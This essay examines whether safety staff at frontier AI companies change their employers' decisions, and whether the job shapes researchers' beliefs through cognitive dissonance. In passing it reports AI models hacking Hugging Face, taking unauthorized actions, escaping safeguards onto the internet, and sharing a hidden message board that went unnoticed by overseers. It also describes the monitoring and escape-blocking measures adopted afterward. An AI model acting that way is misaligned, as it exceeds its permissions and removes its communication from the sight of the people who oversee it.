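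Interviews with 25 volunteers can show how advice gets lost, but not how often. People with a grievance may also have been more willing to talk. The smallest company in the sample had about 6,000 employees, so the sample couldn't have included OpenAI or Anthropic, which were smaller than that in 2022. The interviewees also worried more about fairness than catastrophe. Today's frontier safety staff have some advantages over them, including written policies that tie safeguards to what a model can do and chief executives who talk publicly about extinction.

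Ali and colleagues also cite a survey in which 80% of people who audit algorithms said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented. This figure doesn't show how often recommendations are adopted, because it would include an auditor who saw 49 of 50 adopted.

### Commitments that Anthropic weakened

A written rule would have helped many of these interviewees, because a junior employee who can point to one doesn't have to win an argument about whether a particular launch is too risky. Anthropic adopted such a rule in 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which said the company would hold back a model if its safeguards weren't ready.

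Anthropic has loosened the policy several times. It dropped an early promise to define the safeguards for the next level of danger before training models at the current one. The biggest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic used the third version to abandon its commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risk. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, explained the change by saying that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models," Firstpost reported. He didn't think unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

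Kaplan has a point, since a company that pauses alone may just let a worse one take the lead. But competitors were always likely to be moving ahead quickly when Anthropic had to keep its promise. A commitment that lapses under competition would have restrained Anthropic only when holding back put it at little disadvantage.

The role safety staff played in the change is less clear. They may have fought it and lost, or some of them may have agreed with Kaplan, or helped write the new version because they thought the old one was unworkable. An outsider sees the same document in each case. The episode does show that nobody inside could, or would, hold the company to an earlier promise that was hard to keep.

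The policy advocate Nathan Calvin put this change on a list of Anthropic's failings in October 2026. According to Mowshowitz, the list also included a second, weaker safety framework that set no binding rules for how the company uses its models internally, and a letter to Congress that blamed hacking by Claude on misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked back the letter. In a long reply, Dario Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the letter better, but defended the two policy changes as necessary flexibility.

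Amodei also gave his own list of things Anthropic had done for safety in the past year at a cost to its business. It had helped pass SB 53, and argued for a stronger version, when AI regulation was unpopular. It had also delayed Mythos and refused to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were expensive, but he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

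Neither list names a decision that an employee changed. Both are about whether Anthropic is careful, and a company might be careful because its founders are. Amodei was working on AI risk by 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. If he would have made the same choices with a safety team half the size, those choices are a reason to admire him, or to want Anthropic ahead of its competitors, but not a reason to think that a new recruit could influence the company.

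### Safety research in the products

Safety staff have a better record of changing the models themselves. Anthropic says on its *Alignment* page that its alignment researchers develop methods, environments and datasets for training Claude, and work on the character that Claude should have. Their work is part of how the company makes the product, so they don't have to persuade a product manager to take an interest.

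That is real influence over what millions of people use, but the company often gives up little by allowing it, because customers want a model that does what they ask and doesn't lie to them. Methods that customers dislike are a better test of how much influence safety staff have.

Biological safeguards are a good example. Anthropic's filters block requests that might help someone make a biological weapon. Mowshowitz calls them "crazy aggressive," so they presumably also annoy biologists with legitimate questions. Amodei says the company made them strong because trials of whether its models help people with such work had concerning results, and because it had seen and blocked possible attempts at misuse. Tests by staff therefore seem to have led to a safeguard that costs the company business. Fear of lawsuits or a public disaster might have led to the same filters, but managers could not have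 responded to the test results if nobody had run the tests.

Safety work has also delayed some launches. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. It still isn't public whether the classifier team asked for the pause or executives ordered it.

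Other safeguards came only after something had gone wrong. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and Claude also took unauthorized actions. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI then introduced monitoring that should alert its safety and security staff within 30 minutes of worrying behavior by a model. If they can't resolve the alert in that time, the model should be paused automatically. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment. Safety staff presumably designed much of this. But *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had shared what amounted to a message board during months of training, and that the company detected it only after the hack. Any safety staff who had asked for better monitoring before the summer had not been given it.

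### Evaluators with a desk inside

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. One reason he gave was an admission about the company's safety reports, which run to hundreds of pages: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

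Anthropic announced the arrangement in October. Six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got this access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators, including METR, that let OpenAI redact confidential material and ask to delay publication.

This had consequences for Anthropic almost at once. On November 5, METR estimated from internal data that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with research. METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days later, the company told investors that it had met its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research, though it said it based this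 on what it expected of future models. Later that month, it announced a delay to its next training run.

The order of events suggests that METR's findings mattered, but Anthropic had its own data and may have been heading for the same conclusion. It is also unclear who should get credit for letting METR in. Amodei presents it as a voluntary step by Anthropic, and notes that a White House accord on superintelligence has since called for something similar across the industry. People outside the company had pushed for it, and employees may have too.

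If embedded evaluators are effective, they weaken one argument for taking a job at a lab. METR's staff can see internal evidence and publish conclusions that embarrass the company, without owning its shares or helping to build its models. But they can't do everything an employee could. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

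### Pauses, transfers and a delayed training run

Between August and November 2026, both leading companies slowed some of their work, starting with OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on August 19 that the company had paused some work, after Sam Altman said its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment." Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevented the behavior that might make such a pause necessary.

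Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had also slowed down. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it had paused training in some environments to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around its models. It had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams had stopped developing new features. In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models because one of its internal models had got around security safeguards and onto the internet without permission, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026).

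These measures were expensive, but they are weak evidence for the influence of safety staff, because a company that had just suffered a loss would have reason to take them whatever its safety staff said.

Anthropic's decision in November is more interesting because, according to Amodei, no incident or suspected incident prompted it. He announced on November 30 that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed better alignment and better security around its weights than it had at the time. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who steals them has the model.

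Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that make models more capable, to alignment, security and safeguards work. Now it was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability leads. That is over a quarter of the number of safety staff Parmy Olson counted at four companies combined. Some of the people Anthropic moved went to security, which she may not have included, but this is a big change on almost any definition. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also not use it for research on making future models more capable.

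Amodei points out that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company with a three-month lead would lose half of it by waiting six weeks. The actual loss is probably smaller. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that smaller-scale research continues, and that Amodei expects it to make up some of the lost time, "but far from all." OpenAI had also had a recent delay. The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the 60 days or more that Amodei wants Congress to require.

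Investors don't seem to have minded the delay. Anthropic had been a public company for less than two weeks, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially because rumors had circulated all weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Still, the rise is some evidence against the claim that shareholders would never tolerate a delay.

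Some readers wondered whether the delay was real. In the discussion under StanislavKrym's post, one asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a batch of models and planned to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Another answered that somebody would blow the whistle if the company used such a public statement as cover for racing ahead. On this view, safety staff can matter without steering the company, because they are witnesses who make it risky for their employer to lie. This works only if enough people know the original schedule and at least one of them would talk.

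If the delay is real, safety staff are one of several groups that could claim credit for it. Days earlier, Axios had published its report on employees' doubts about their companies' strongest models. In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had publicly agreed with a departing colleague that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). The people who decided on the delay had very likely heard some of this.

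But Anthropic also faced plenty of pressure from outside. More than 100 protesters gathered at its headquarters on the day of its market debut, and a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) also reports that calls for a slowdown had been growing for months as models appeared to evade human instructions. Amodei was also asking Congress for a law that would slow his competitors, a request that looks better coming from someone who has already slowed down.

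In the September essay, according to Ball's summary, he gave two reasons for wanting a slower pace: AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Neither is a recommendation from his staff, although staff presumably measured the speedup.

The delay is weak evidence that Anthropic's safety staff have real influence if other pressures could plausibly have caused it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that the staff have real influence and that they have almost none. They would have given a delay like this a 60% chance if the staff were influential, and a 40% chance if nobody heeded them, since the protests, the politics and Amodei's own worries might still have caused it. After hearing of the delay, they should raise their probability of real influence from 50% to 60%.

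The delay counts against the strongest version of the critics' case. Joe Rogero expected commercial pressure to keep a company from following advice to stop, but Anthropic paused a major training run without an accident forcing it to. Mowshowitz is less impressed, writing in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the company sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the short term and sometimes doesn't. He considers even its best practices "woefully inadequate."

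Anthropic chose the delay after it had dropped the promise that might have required one, so the decision is better evidence of what its leaders want now. But it gives safety staff nothing to rely on if the leaders change their minds next year.

### When staff act together

Employees have forced a frontier company to reverse a decision at least once, though not over safety. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Three days later, most of the staff signed a letter telling the board to resign and bring him back. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. They said they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had offered all of them jobs. Altman was chief executive again within two days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

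No safety team has had as much success as the OpenAI staff who signed the letter calling for Altman's return. Nearly all their colleagues agreed with them, they had somewhere else to work, and the company would have been worth little without them. They also had a financial reason to want him back, because a planned sale of employees' shares, at a valuation of about $86 billion, was in doubt while he was out. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, wanted him back too. The episode shows that staff have enormous power when they agree with each other and their demand serves both their own and investors' financial interests. It also weakened the board, which OpenAI had set up to put its mission ahead of profit. Sutskever, who was then leading the Superalignment team, signed the letter even though he had voted to remove Altman.

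*Pacing the Frontier* was a much gentler document. More than 1,100 employees of frontier companies had signed it when it came out on July 28, 2026, and later signatures presumably explain why some accounts give more than 1,300. The signers were very roughly a tenth of the workforce Olson counted. They addressed their request to the US government. They didn't ask their employers to slow down on their own, and nobody threatened to leave. Axios called "pacing" an anodyne term that all the frontier companies could support, and added in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

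Within about four months of the letter, though, the heads of both companies had called for limits on AI development, and each company had delayed a training run. It's hard to tell how much the letter contributed, because the full story of the Hugging Face attack came out in the same weeks, and *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes many people becoming far more alarmed as they learned the details. The letter may have mattered mostly by making it respectable to say in public what many employees already thought. Support from a thousand employees can also help a chief executive who wants to slow down.

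Unlike the 2023 letter, the 2026 letter contained no threat. Safety staff could include one in a future letter. For instance, they might promise to stop work on a model if the company began training it before outside evaluators had approved its security. They would need enough capability researchers to join them, because managers can train a model much more easily without its safety team than without the people who know how to train it.

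Researchers also have some of this leverage over companies they turn down. Amodei asks recruits to tell those companies why they declined, and if he is right about the effect, a talented researcher can push several companies at once this way. Mowshowitz likes the practice but worries that candidates may praise whatever they think Anthropic wants praised, which would give its rivals a false idea of what recruits care about.

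### What evidence would settle it

Almost everything above comes from executives, departing staff or journalists, who each know only part of what happened. The missing evidence is a routine record of what safety staff recommended and what the company then did.

The obvious statistic to take from such a record is how often managers overrule safety staff, but it would mislead. The ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed took care over what they asked for and how they asked. A team that only proposes what managers already want will almost never lose. Compare two imaginary teams over a year:

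| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 100 | 20 |
| Accepted | 90 | 8 |
| Accepted, but managers had already planned to do it | 86 | 1 |
| Decisions the team changed | 4 | 7 |

Managers overruled Team A 10% of the time and Team B 60% of the time, yet Team B changed more decisions. But counting changed decisions still gives a delayed launch the same weight as a reworded warning, so a useful log would also include what the company gave up for each change.

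Filling in the third row requires knowing what managers intended before they heard from the safety team. The person in charge of a launch could write down the planned date and safeguards before the safety review begins. The reviewers would then write down what they wanted and how serious they thought the danger was. Afterward, the company would log what it did, who decided, and why, including whether the plan changed because a new law came into force or a rival had an accident.

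A log of the safety team's recommendations would miss some concerns because of the effectiveness trap, in which staff stay quiet to preserve their influence. The log of a thoroughly intimidated team might therefore show little conflict. A confidential survey could record how often safety staff say they held back a concern in the past six months because they expected managers to ignore it. It would also be worth asking capability staff whether the safety team had changed anything they did, since they have less reason to exaggerate its influence.

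Companies won't publish such logs in full, because that would reveal unreleased products and unfixed weaknesses. Embedded evaluators could read them, publish the totals, and describe a few cases in general terms. The company could still redact what they publish, so it would help to agree in advance on a few figures it couldn't remove. Evaluators could also compare launches before and after a company dissolves a safety team. If safeguards and delays stay much the same, the team probably wasn't changing many decisions.

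Anthropic has an early opportunity in January to show whether its safety staff can influence its decisions. Amodei has said the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security, and by early December it had given no firm date for starting the training run. It could say beforehand what would count as enough progress and who will judge. It could also ask its alignment and security leads to send METR their written verdicts before the executives decide. If the leads say no and Anthropic waits while OpenAI and Google carry on, there will be much stronger evidence than there is now that safety staff have changed what a frontier company did. If Anthropic starts training over their objections, METR will at least have a dated record of them.

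## Whether the job changes what researchers believe

If several years at Anthropic have changed what its alignment lead counts as safe, an honest "yes" in that person's written verdict could still be wrong. Holly Elmore's warning that the companies corrupt people who join them is an extreme version of this worry. Psychologists have studied since the 1950s how people's conduct changes their beliefs, and economists have modelled workers who convince themselves that a dangerous job is safe. Hardly any of this research concerns AI staff, so the direct evidence comes mostly from a few people who left and described what had happened to them.

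### Four ways to ease the discomfort

The American psychologist Leon Festinger published his theory of cognitive dissonance in 1957. He argued that when people's beliefs clash with each other or with their conduct, they feel discomfort and try to reduce it, often without noticing.

Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone but works for a company building it can ease that conflict in four ways. They can resign, decide that AI is less dangerous than they thought, or keep both the job and the fear and add another belief that reconciles them. They can also play the conflict down, perhaps by telling themselves that one job among thousands hardly matters.

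FORRT's open textbook chapter *Cognitive Dissonance* describes a man who eats meat against his own values. He might persuade himself that "ethical meat" doesn't really harm animals, so that he can keep eating meat without giving up his values. Similarly, an AI researcher who accepts the inside-influence argument can keep believing that AI may well end in catastrophe and still feel at ease at work, because the danger has become the reason for being there. Many people at the companies still think the risk is high, so they generally haven't escaped the discomfort by deciding that AI is safe.

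*Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959), a later paper by Festinger and James Carlsmith (not the Carlsmith at Anthropic), gives a rough formula for the amount of dissonance. The total depends on D / (D + C), where D is everything that clashes with what a person has done, weighted by importance, and C is everything that supports it.

Suppose, with invented weights, that a researcher's fear of AI counts for 8 against the job and the interesting work counts for 2 in its favour. The ratio of the weight against the job to the total weight is 8/10, or 0.8. If the researcher comes to believe that the job makes a catastrophe less likely, and this counts for another 10 in its favour, the ratio drops to 8/20, or 0.4, even though the fear still counts for 8. To lower the ratio as much just by worrying less, the researcher would have to cut the weight of the fear from 8 to about 1.3.

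So a survey that asked AI staff only for the chance of a catastrophe could miss the belief most likely to have changed, which is what they think their own work achieves. Believing the inside-influence argument would ease the discomfort whether or not the argument was true, so the fact that people at the companies find it comforting doesn't count against it. But that comfort gives them a reason to check the argument more carefully than one they could happily give up.

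### One dollar or twenty

Festinger and Carlsmith tested part of the theory on 71 male students at Stanford. Each student spent half an hour repeatedly filling and emptying a tray of 12 spools, then another half hour turning 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time. The tasks were meant to be dull. The experimenter then said that an assistant normally told the next participant the tasks were enjoyable, but couldn't come that day. He offered some students one dollar to do it instead and others twenty dollars, which would be worth more than $200 today. A third group was not asked.

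The "next participant" was a female undergraduate who was in on the experiment. Afterwards, an interviewer who didn't know which group each student was in asked them to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5. Festinger and Carlsmith discarded the results of 11 students, mostly for becoming suspicious, refusing the money, or telling the woman the truth, which left 20 in each group.

Students who had not lied rated the tasks −0.45 on average. Those who had lied for twenty dollars rated them −0.05, which is hardly different, and those who had lied for one dollar rated them +1.35. Festinger and Carlsmith concluded that the students paid twenty dollars had a good enough reason to lie, so they could go on thinking the tasks were boring, while those paid one dollar did not and came to believe part of what they had said.

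The interviewer also asked the students how scientifically important the experiment was. The experimenter had told them that he needed their help to complete the study, so they could justify the lie by deciding that it served valuable research. An AI researcher who decides that the job serves humanity is doing something similar. The one-dollar group rated the experiment as more important than the twenty-dollar group did, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

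The main result is a problem for critics who say that high salaries distort people's judgement. Well-paid staff at AI companies who accept that they are there for the money resemble the students who were paid twenty dollars, and have little need to change their beliefs. An engineer who says "I think this is reckless, but the pay is incredible" may see the danger clearly.

A safety researcher who insists that the money doesn't matter is more like a student paid one dollar, because neither can easily give the pay as their reason. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) describes several moments that would have made it harder for staff to accept money as a reason for being there. He had a junior role at the company in 2022 and 2023, and he warns that he wrote the memoir from memory. When he joined, a recruiter asked whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to good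 causes, as the founders had done, and he wasn't sure whether the job offer depended on his saying yes. After the company brought in a sushi chef one evening, a co-founder posted that they weren't there to get rich and that he would rather have had rice and beans. At lunch, somebody said that they had all come because they were worried about extinction. A teammate answered that some of them just wanted to build cool things, and there was an awkward pause.

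Customs like these probably discourage people who only want to get rich. But if Festinger was right, they also make it harder for everyone else to live with doubts about the company, because employees can no longer respectably say they work there for the money. A pledge to give shares away may therefore reduce the bias that comes from financial interest but strengthen the bias that comes from needing to justify the job.

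In *Crime and Punishment Again* (1986), William Dickens found a similar effect in an economic model of crime. He argues that when punishment is mild, people who obey the law may need to tell themselves that crime isn't worth it, which helps keep them honest when they are tempted. When punishment is severe, they don't need that belief, so more of them may give in.

Pay at an AI company differs somewhat from the twenty dollars, though, because an employee with shares gains a lot if the company turns out to be safe and successful, while the students gained nothing if the tasks really were fun. Shares therefore give employees a motive for wishful thinking as well as an excuse for taking the job.

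### A replication in 39 laboratories

Twenty students is a small group, and many well-known results in psychology have failed when other researchers repeated the experiments on more people. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested a later version of the 1959 experiment on 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. By then researchers had mostly switched from varying the payment to varying how free people felt to refuse, on the theory that people who had no choice can blame the experimenter and have nothing to justify. The replication was modeled on a 1983 study that had reported a very large effect with only ten people in each group.

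Two groups of students wrote arguments for an unpopular policy, usually higher tuition fees at their own university. Experimenters reminded the first group that they could refuse, and simply told the second to write. A third group was also free to refuse, but wrote about other policies. The students then rated the unpopular policy from 1 to 9. Most had also rated it at least a week earlier, so the experimenters could measure how much each of those students' opinions had changed.

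| What the students did | How free they felt to refuse (1 to 9) | Average rise in support for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Argued for it, with a reminder that they could refuse | 6.50 | 1.00 |
| Argued for it, without the reminder | 4.44 | 0.97 |
| Wrote about other policies | 6.91 | 0.47 |

The reminder made students feel freer but had no detectable effect on their opinions. This is a serious problem for the version of the theory that many psychologists had come to accept, in which people change their beliefs because they freely chose to act against them. Arguing for the policy, however, raised support by about half a point more than writing about something else did, and this effect did not clearly differ between laboratories.

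Vaidis and colleagues varied choice, not pay, so they didn't test whether the one-dollar result would replicate. It is also unclear whether dissonance caused the effect they did find. Students who argued for the policy felt more conflicted than the others, as Festinger would have expected. But among those who wrote by choice, the ones who felt most conflicted ended up least in favour of it. The students may instead have persuaded themselves by thinking of good arguments. Festinger and Carlsmith considered this explanation in 1959. They recorded their own students' conversations and found that those paid one dollar had argued no harder than those paid twenty.

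Self-persuasion may be the greater worry at an AI company, since it can affect people who feel no guilt about their work. Staff who draft the case for a release, or answer critics on the company's behalf, spend their working hours thinking of reasons the company is right. James Thomson's colleague, who spent most of his time answering critics of the Vietnam War, was in the same position. One essay had only a small effect, though. Most of the students still firmly opposed higher fees a few minutes after writing in favour of them. Three years of such writing might have a large effect, or the effect of each piece might wear off overnight. If the effects do add up, a company could counteract them fairly easily by having the same people write the best case for stopping.

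### Workers who decide that a job is safe

In 1982 George Akerlof and William Dickens used cognitive dissonance to model dangerous work. In the Foundation for Economic Education's summary, workers take a hazardous job because it pays more, then convince themselves it isn't hazardous, and so don't buy safety equipment they could have had. The economist Bryan Caplan, a former student of Dickens, explains in *The Contributions of William T. Dickens* that these workers are fully rational and deliberately choose to be irrational because dissonance is so unpleasant.

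A simplified example with invented numbers shows how that could make sense. A factory worker has a 2% chance each year of an accident that would cost $100,000, an average loss of $2,000 a year. Next year, a $500 guard that prevents the accident will go on sale. This year's risk is the same whatever the worker believes. A worker who accepts the danger will be frightened this year and buy the guard next year. One who decides the job is safe will avoid the fear but see no reason to buy the guard, and so will face the $2,000 average loss again next year.

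If a year of fear is as bad as losing $1,000, facing the facts is the equivalent of losing $1,500 and believing the job is safe is the equivalent of losing $2,000, so the worker should face the facts. If the fear is as bad as losing $2,000, facing the facts is the equivalent of losing $2,500, and the worker is better off with the false belief. If a law made everyone buy the guard, the worker could have the comforting belief and be safe for $500.

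The example also implies that experience can make people worse at judging a new safeguard. Someone hired after the guard went on sale would buy it, because they wouldn't have spent a year talking themselves out of being afraid. One could check whether recent recruits at an AI company are more willing than long-serving staff to delay a release for a new kind of test.

An AI employee also has much less to lose personally from a false belief than the factory worker does. Suppose an employee could reduce the chance that everyone dies by one in a million by staying alert to danger, and that they value their own life at $10 million. Staying alert is then worth $10 to them. If it also keeps them awake at night, they have a selfish reason to stop paying attention, even though that reduction would save about 8,000 lives on average.

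Most people who go into AI safety care about those other lives, which gives them more reason to get the facts right. But caring also makes the thought that their work might be making things worse more painful to them than it would be to somebody who came for the money, so they get more comfort from mistakenly believing that it isn't. The model doesn't settle which effect is stronger.

Real workers seem to judge danger more accurately than the model might suggest. Econlib's *Job Safety* describes a survey of 496 workers in which the share who called their job dangerous rose with the injury rate in their industry. In *Risk Perception, Dread, and the Value of Statistical Life*, Singleton found almost no relationship between real and perceived danger among workers without a high school diploma, but a stronger one among more educated workers. That is mildly reassuring about AI researchers, who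 are usually highly educated. But loggers can learn about their risks from other loggers' injuries, while safety researchers have no such experience to learn from because the kind of AI catastrophe they fear hasn't happened yet.

People also underestimate danger because they get used to it. *How Can Behavioral Economics Inform Research on Workplace Injuries?* (Seabury, Reville and colleagues, 2005) cites a survey of 915 workers on Norwegian oil platforms, who mostly associated risk with disasters and major accidents rather than their routine tasks. Construction workers in another study overestimated the danger of tasks they rarely did and underestimated that of everyday ones. Even with no conflict to resolve, a researcher who starts a training run every week might likewise fear a future superintelligence but stop noticing the risk in this week's run.

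### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh published the letter to his former colleagues at Anthropic on November 26, 2026. He had resigned about three months earlier, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. He accuses no one of bad faith, and believes that the company was founded on a sincere idea, that it tends to hire altruistic people, and that Dario Amodei cares immensely about the world.

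Zarkesh's argument starts from this good opinion of the company. If Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, there is an altruistic case for keeping it ahead. Anyone who accepts that case will find it easier to justify safety compromises that help the company stay at the frontier. Zarkesh gradually became disturbed by how strong the reasons had to be before Anthropic would risk falling behind.

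He thinks this explains how the company's strategy changed. At first Anthropic wasn't sure whether it should do capability research at all. Later it planned to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward. Eventually it came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, as desirable. Zarkesh also mentions the abandoned promise to pause, and a recent reversal on whether business customers could stop Anthropic from keeping their data. Each step might have been reasonable given the one before, but someone who joined for the original strategy could have ended up doing work they would have refused at the start.

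Zarkesh believes that Anthropic has significantly accelerated the race by pushing the frontier forward and pressuring OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improvement. He thinks it has also helped China through distillation, which means training one model on another's output.

Distrust of competitors helps Anthropic justify its hurry. Zarkesh thinks it also helps people whose identity depends on being altruistic avoid the thought that their work may be harmful, which they find extremely uncomfortable. In Festinger's terms, this distrust is a supporting belief, and giving it up would bring the discomfort back.

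Zarkesh's colleagues were intelligent, well-meaning and biased in many of the same ways, which made the biases hard to see. He was already questioning the company's effect on the world while he worked there. Even so, he writes, "I didn't fully appreciate the extent of my own motivated reasoning until I left."

Zarkesh thinks that Anthropic is now in an extraordinary position to do good, and his letter does not call on anyone to resign. He also thinks that justifying Anthropic's existence no longer requires a low opinion of its competitors. His immediate concern is an agreement between the companies to slow down. Even with outside evaluators, such an agreement would leave room for interpretation, so each company would have to trust the others to respect its spirit. He worries that people at Anthropic will find that difficult.

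Zarkesh's account of how he changed his mind deserves some weight, because such a change is embarrassing to admit. But people also justify decisions to leave, and someone who has given up a good job has a reason to think worse of it. After resigning, he had hundreds of conversations over three months with staff at other labs, people in AI safety, and journalists, and he was surprised by how much his views shifted. Perhaps distance let him see clearly, or perhaps his new acquaintances influenced him as his old colleagues had. He also credits Anthropic for its recent sacrifices, which he wouldn't need to do if he only wanted to feel better about resigning.

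Zarkesh worked on capabilities and research infrastructure, so any good he could claim to do depended largely on whether it was good for Anthropic to stay ahead. A safety researcher can reject the idea that Anthropic should stay ahead and still think their own research reduces the risk. His letter is therefore better evidence about the many people who help a supposedly careful company compete than about its safety teams.

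Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, made a milder statement. In a resignation letter quoted in VKTR's *A World in Peril*, he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions," in himself and in the organization. Sharma could apparently still see this uncomfortable gap between values and conduct while he worked there, which is nearly the opposite of motivated reasoning.

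### Other reasons to think well of one's employer

Dissonance is only one reason people at a company might believe that it does good. Several other causes would produce much the same opinions in a one-time survey, but they differ in when those opinions should appear and whether they should last.

| Explanation | When the favourable view appears | After the person leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of who joins | Before they apply | Stays about the same |
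| Learning from colleagues | Gradually, as they absorb the team's views | Moves towards the views of new colleagues |
| Financial interest | As their shares become more valuable | Weakens once they have sold the shares |
| Dissonance | Soon after they accept the job | Weakens, because they no longer have to defend it |
| Being right | When they see good evidence | Stays, unless the evidence changes |

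Selection must account for some of the difference in what researchers believe. Chikitani, who studies how workers perceive deadly risks, points out that when the danger of a job is uncertain, the people doing it tend to be those who are optimistic about the danger. Festinger and Carlsmith noted a related problem with an earlier experiment, in which more people agreed to argue against their own opinion when the reward was larger. The people who agree for a large reward differ from those who agree for a small one, so comparing their opinions afterwards proves little. Comparing staff at a company that pays extremely well with staff at a nonprofit has much the same problem.

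Selection continues after people join. *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* cites a finding that workers in high-risk jobs often behave as if they hadn't fully understood the danger when they started. They learn about it from experience, and leave if the wage doesn't make up for it. For example, an AI company might hire 100 people, half of whom think it makes the world safer. If 10 of these believers and 30 of the doubters leave over two years, 40 of the 60 who remain will be believers. Their share will have risen from 50% to 67% although nobody has changed their mind. An outsider who saw only the two percentages could easily conclude that the job had changed people's beliefs.

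Learning from colleagues is harder to judge, as Vendrov's memoir shows. He had expected to help plan how Anthropic's models would benefit people, but found that the company had already made most of the decisions and was seeking customers in areas like automated customer support. He couldn't see how its alignment research would work on much more capable models. But his colleagues were brilliant, and the leaders responded well to criticism. He also knew that he tended to like his own grand theories too much. He told himself to be more open-minded and suppressed his doubts.

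At the opera that December, a friend told Vendrov he was obviously unhappy at Anthropic. Vendrov agreed, and he had a gut feeling that the company wasn't doing what mattered. But he couldn't win any of the arguments, so he decided he needed to work harder and find better evidence.

A reasonable person might do this after meeting cleverer people who disagreed, but so might someone giving in to social pressure. Vendrov may have lost the arguments because his colleagues were right, or because they had argued the same points many times before and he hadn't. The memoir also suggests that he changed what he said more than what he thought. If that is common, the companies employ more doubters than anyone can tell from what their employees say, and the main danger is silence, as it was for Thomson's officials.

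Financial interest and dissonance predict different effects of pay. A large cash salary gives people a good reason to take the job, so according to Festinger it should reduce the pressure to believe in the company. Shares are also a reason to take the job, but their value depends on how well the company does. Suppose two researchers have the same total pay, one entirely in cash and the other half in shares. If financial interest biases people, the one with shares should become more favourable to the company. If dissonance is the main cause, their views should differ little, because both are paid enough to explain why they took the job. A company that paid its safety staff in cash, as Joe Carlsmith suggested one could, would make this comparison possible.

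Equity doesn't stop everyone from leaving. In September, Madison Mills of Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026) that Jacob Coxon had given up his equity to leave Anthropic. He presumably made up his mind while he still had money at stake. We can't tell from his case how many others had similar doubts but found reasons to stay until their shares vested.

The remaining possibility is that staff think well of their company because it deserves it. They see safeguards and decisions that never become public, and some of their confidence may be based on these. One check is to ask people who have the same information but work elsewhere. METR's finding that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration suggests that somebody inside had taken too favourable a view. But staff may word a company report more cautiously than they would speak in private, so the report is an uncertain guide to what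 they believed.

### Pressures on critics

Critics outside the companies have their own reasons to avoid changing their minds. If Joe Rogero came to believe that the companies' safety teams were succeeding, he would have trouble doing his job at MIRI. Critics also have friends and readers who expect them to be critical, and somebody who has called a former ally a sellout would be embarrassed to admit that the ally's work had helped.

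Festinger and Carlsmith's result is, if anything, more worrying for critics of the companies than for people who work at them. Someone who turns down a fortune to work at a small nonprofit can't explain the choice by the money, much like the subjects who were paid only one dollar. The more such a person has given up, the more they need to believe that joining a company would have been wrong, or at least useless. The same might be true of a researcher who leaves a company with no equity.

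Dissonance could also lead critics to make the opposite mistake about the same events. When Anthropic delayed its next model, an employee who wanted to feel better about staying could treat the delay as proof that insiders have influence, while a critic could dismiss it as publicity. Either might be right, but an answer formed before learning how Anthropic made the decision would be suspicious.

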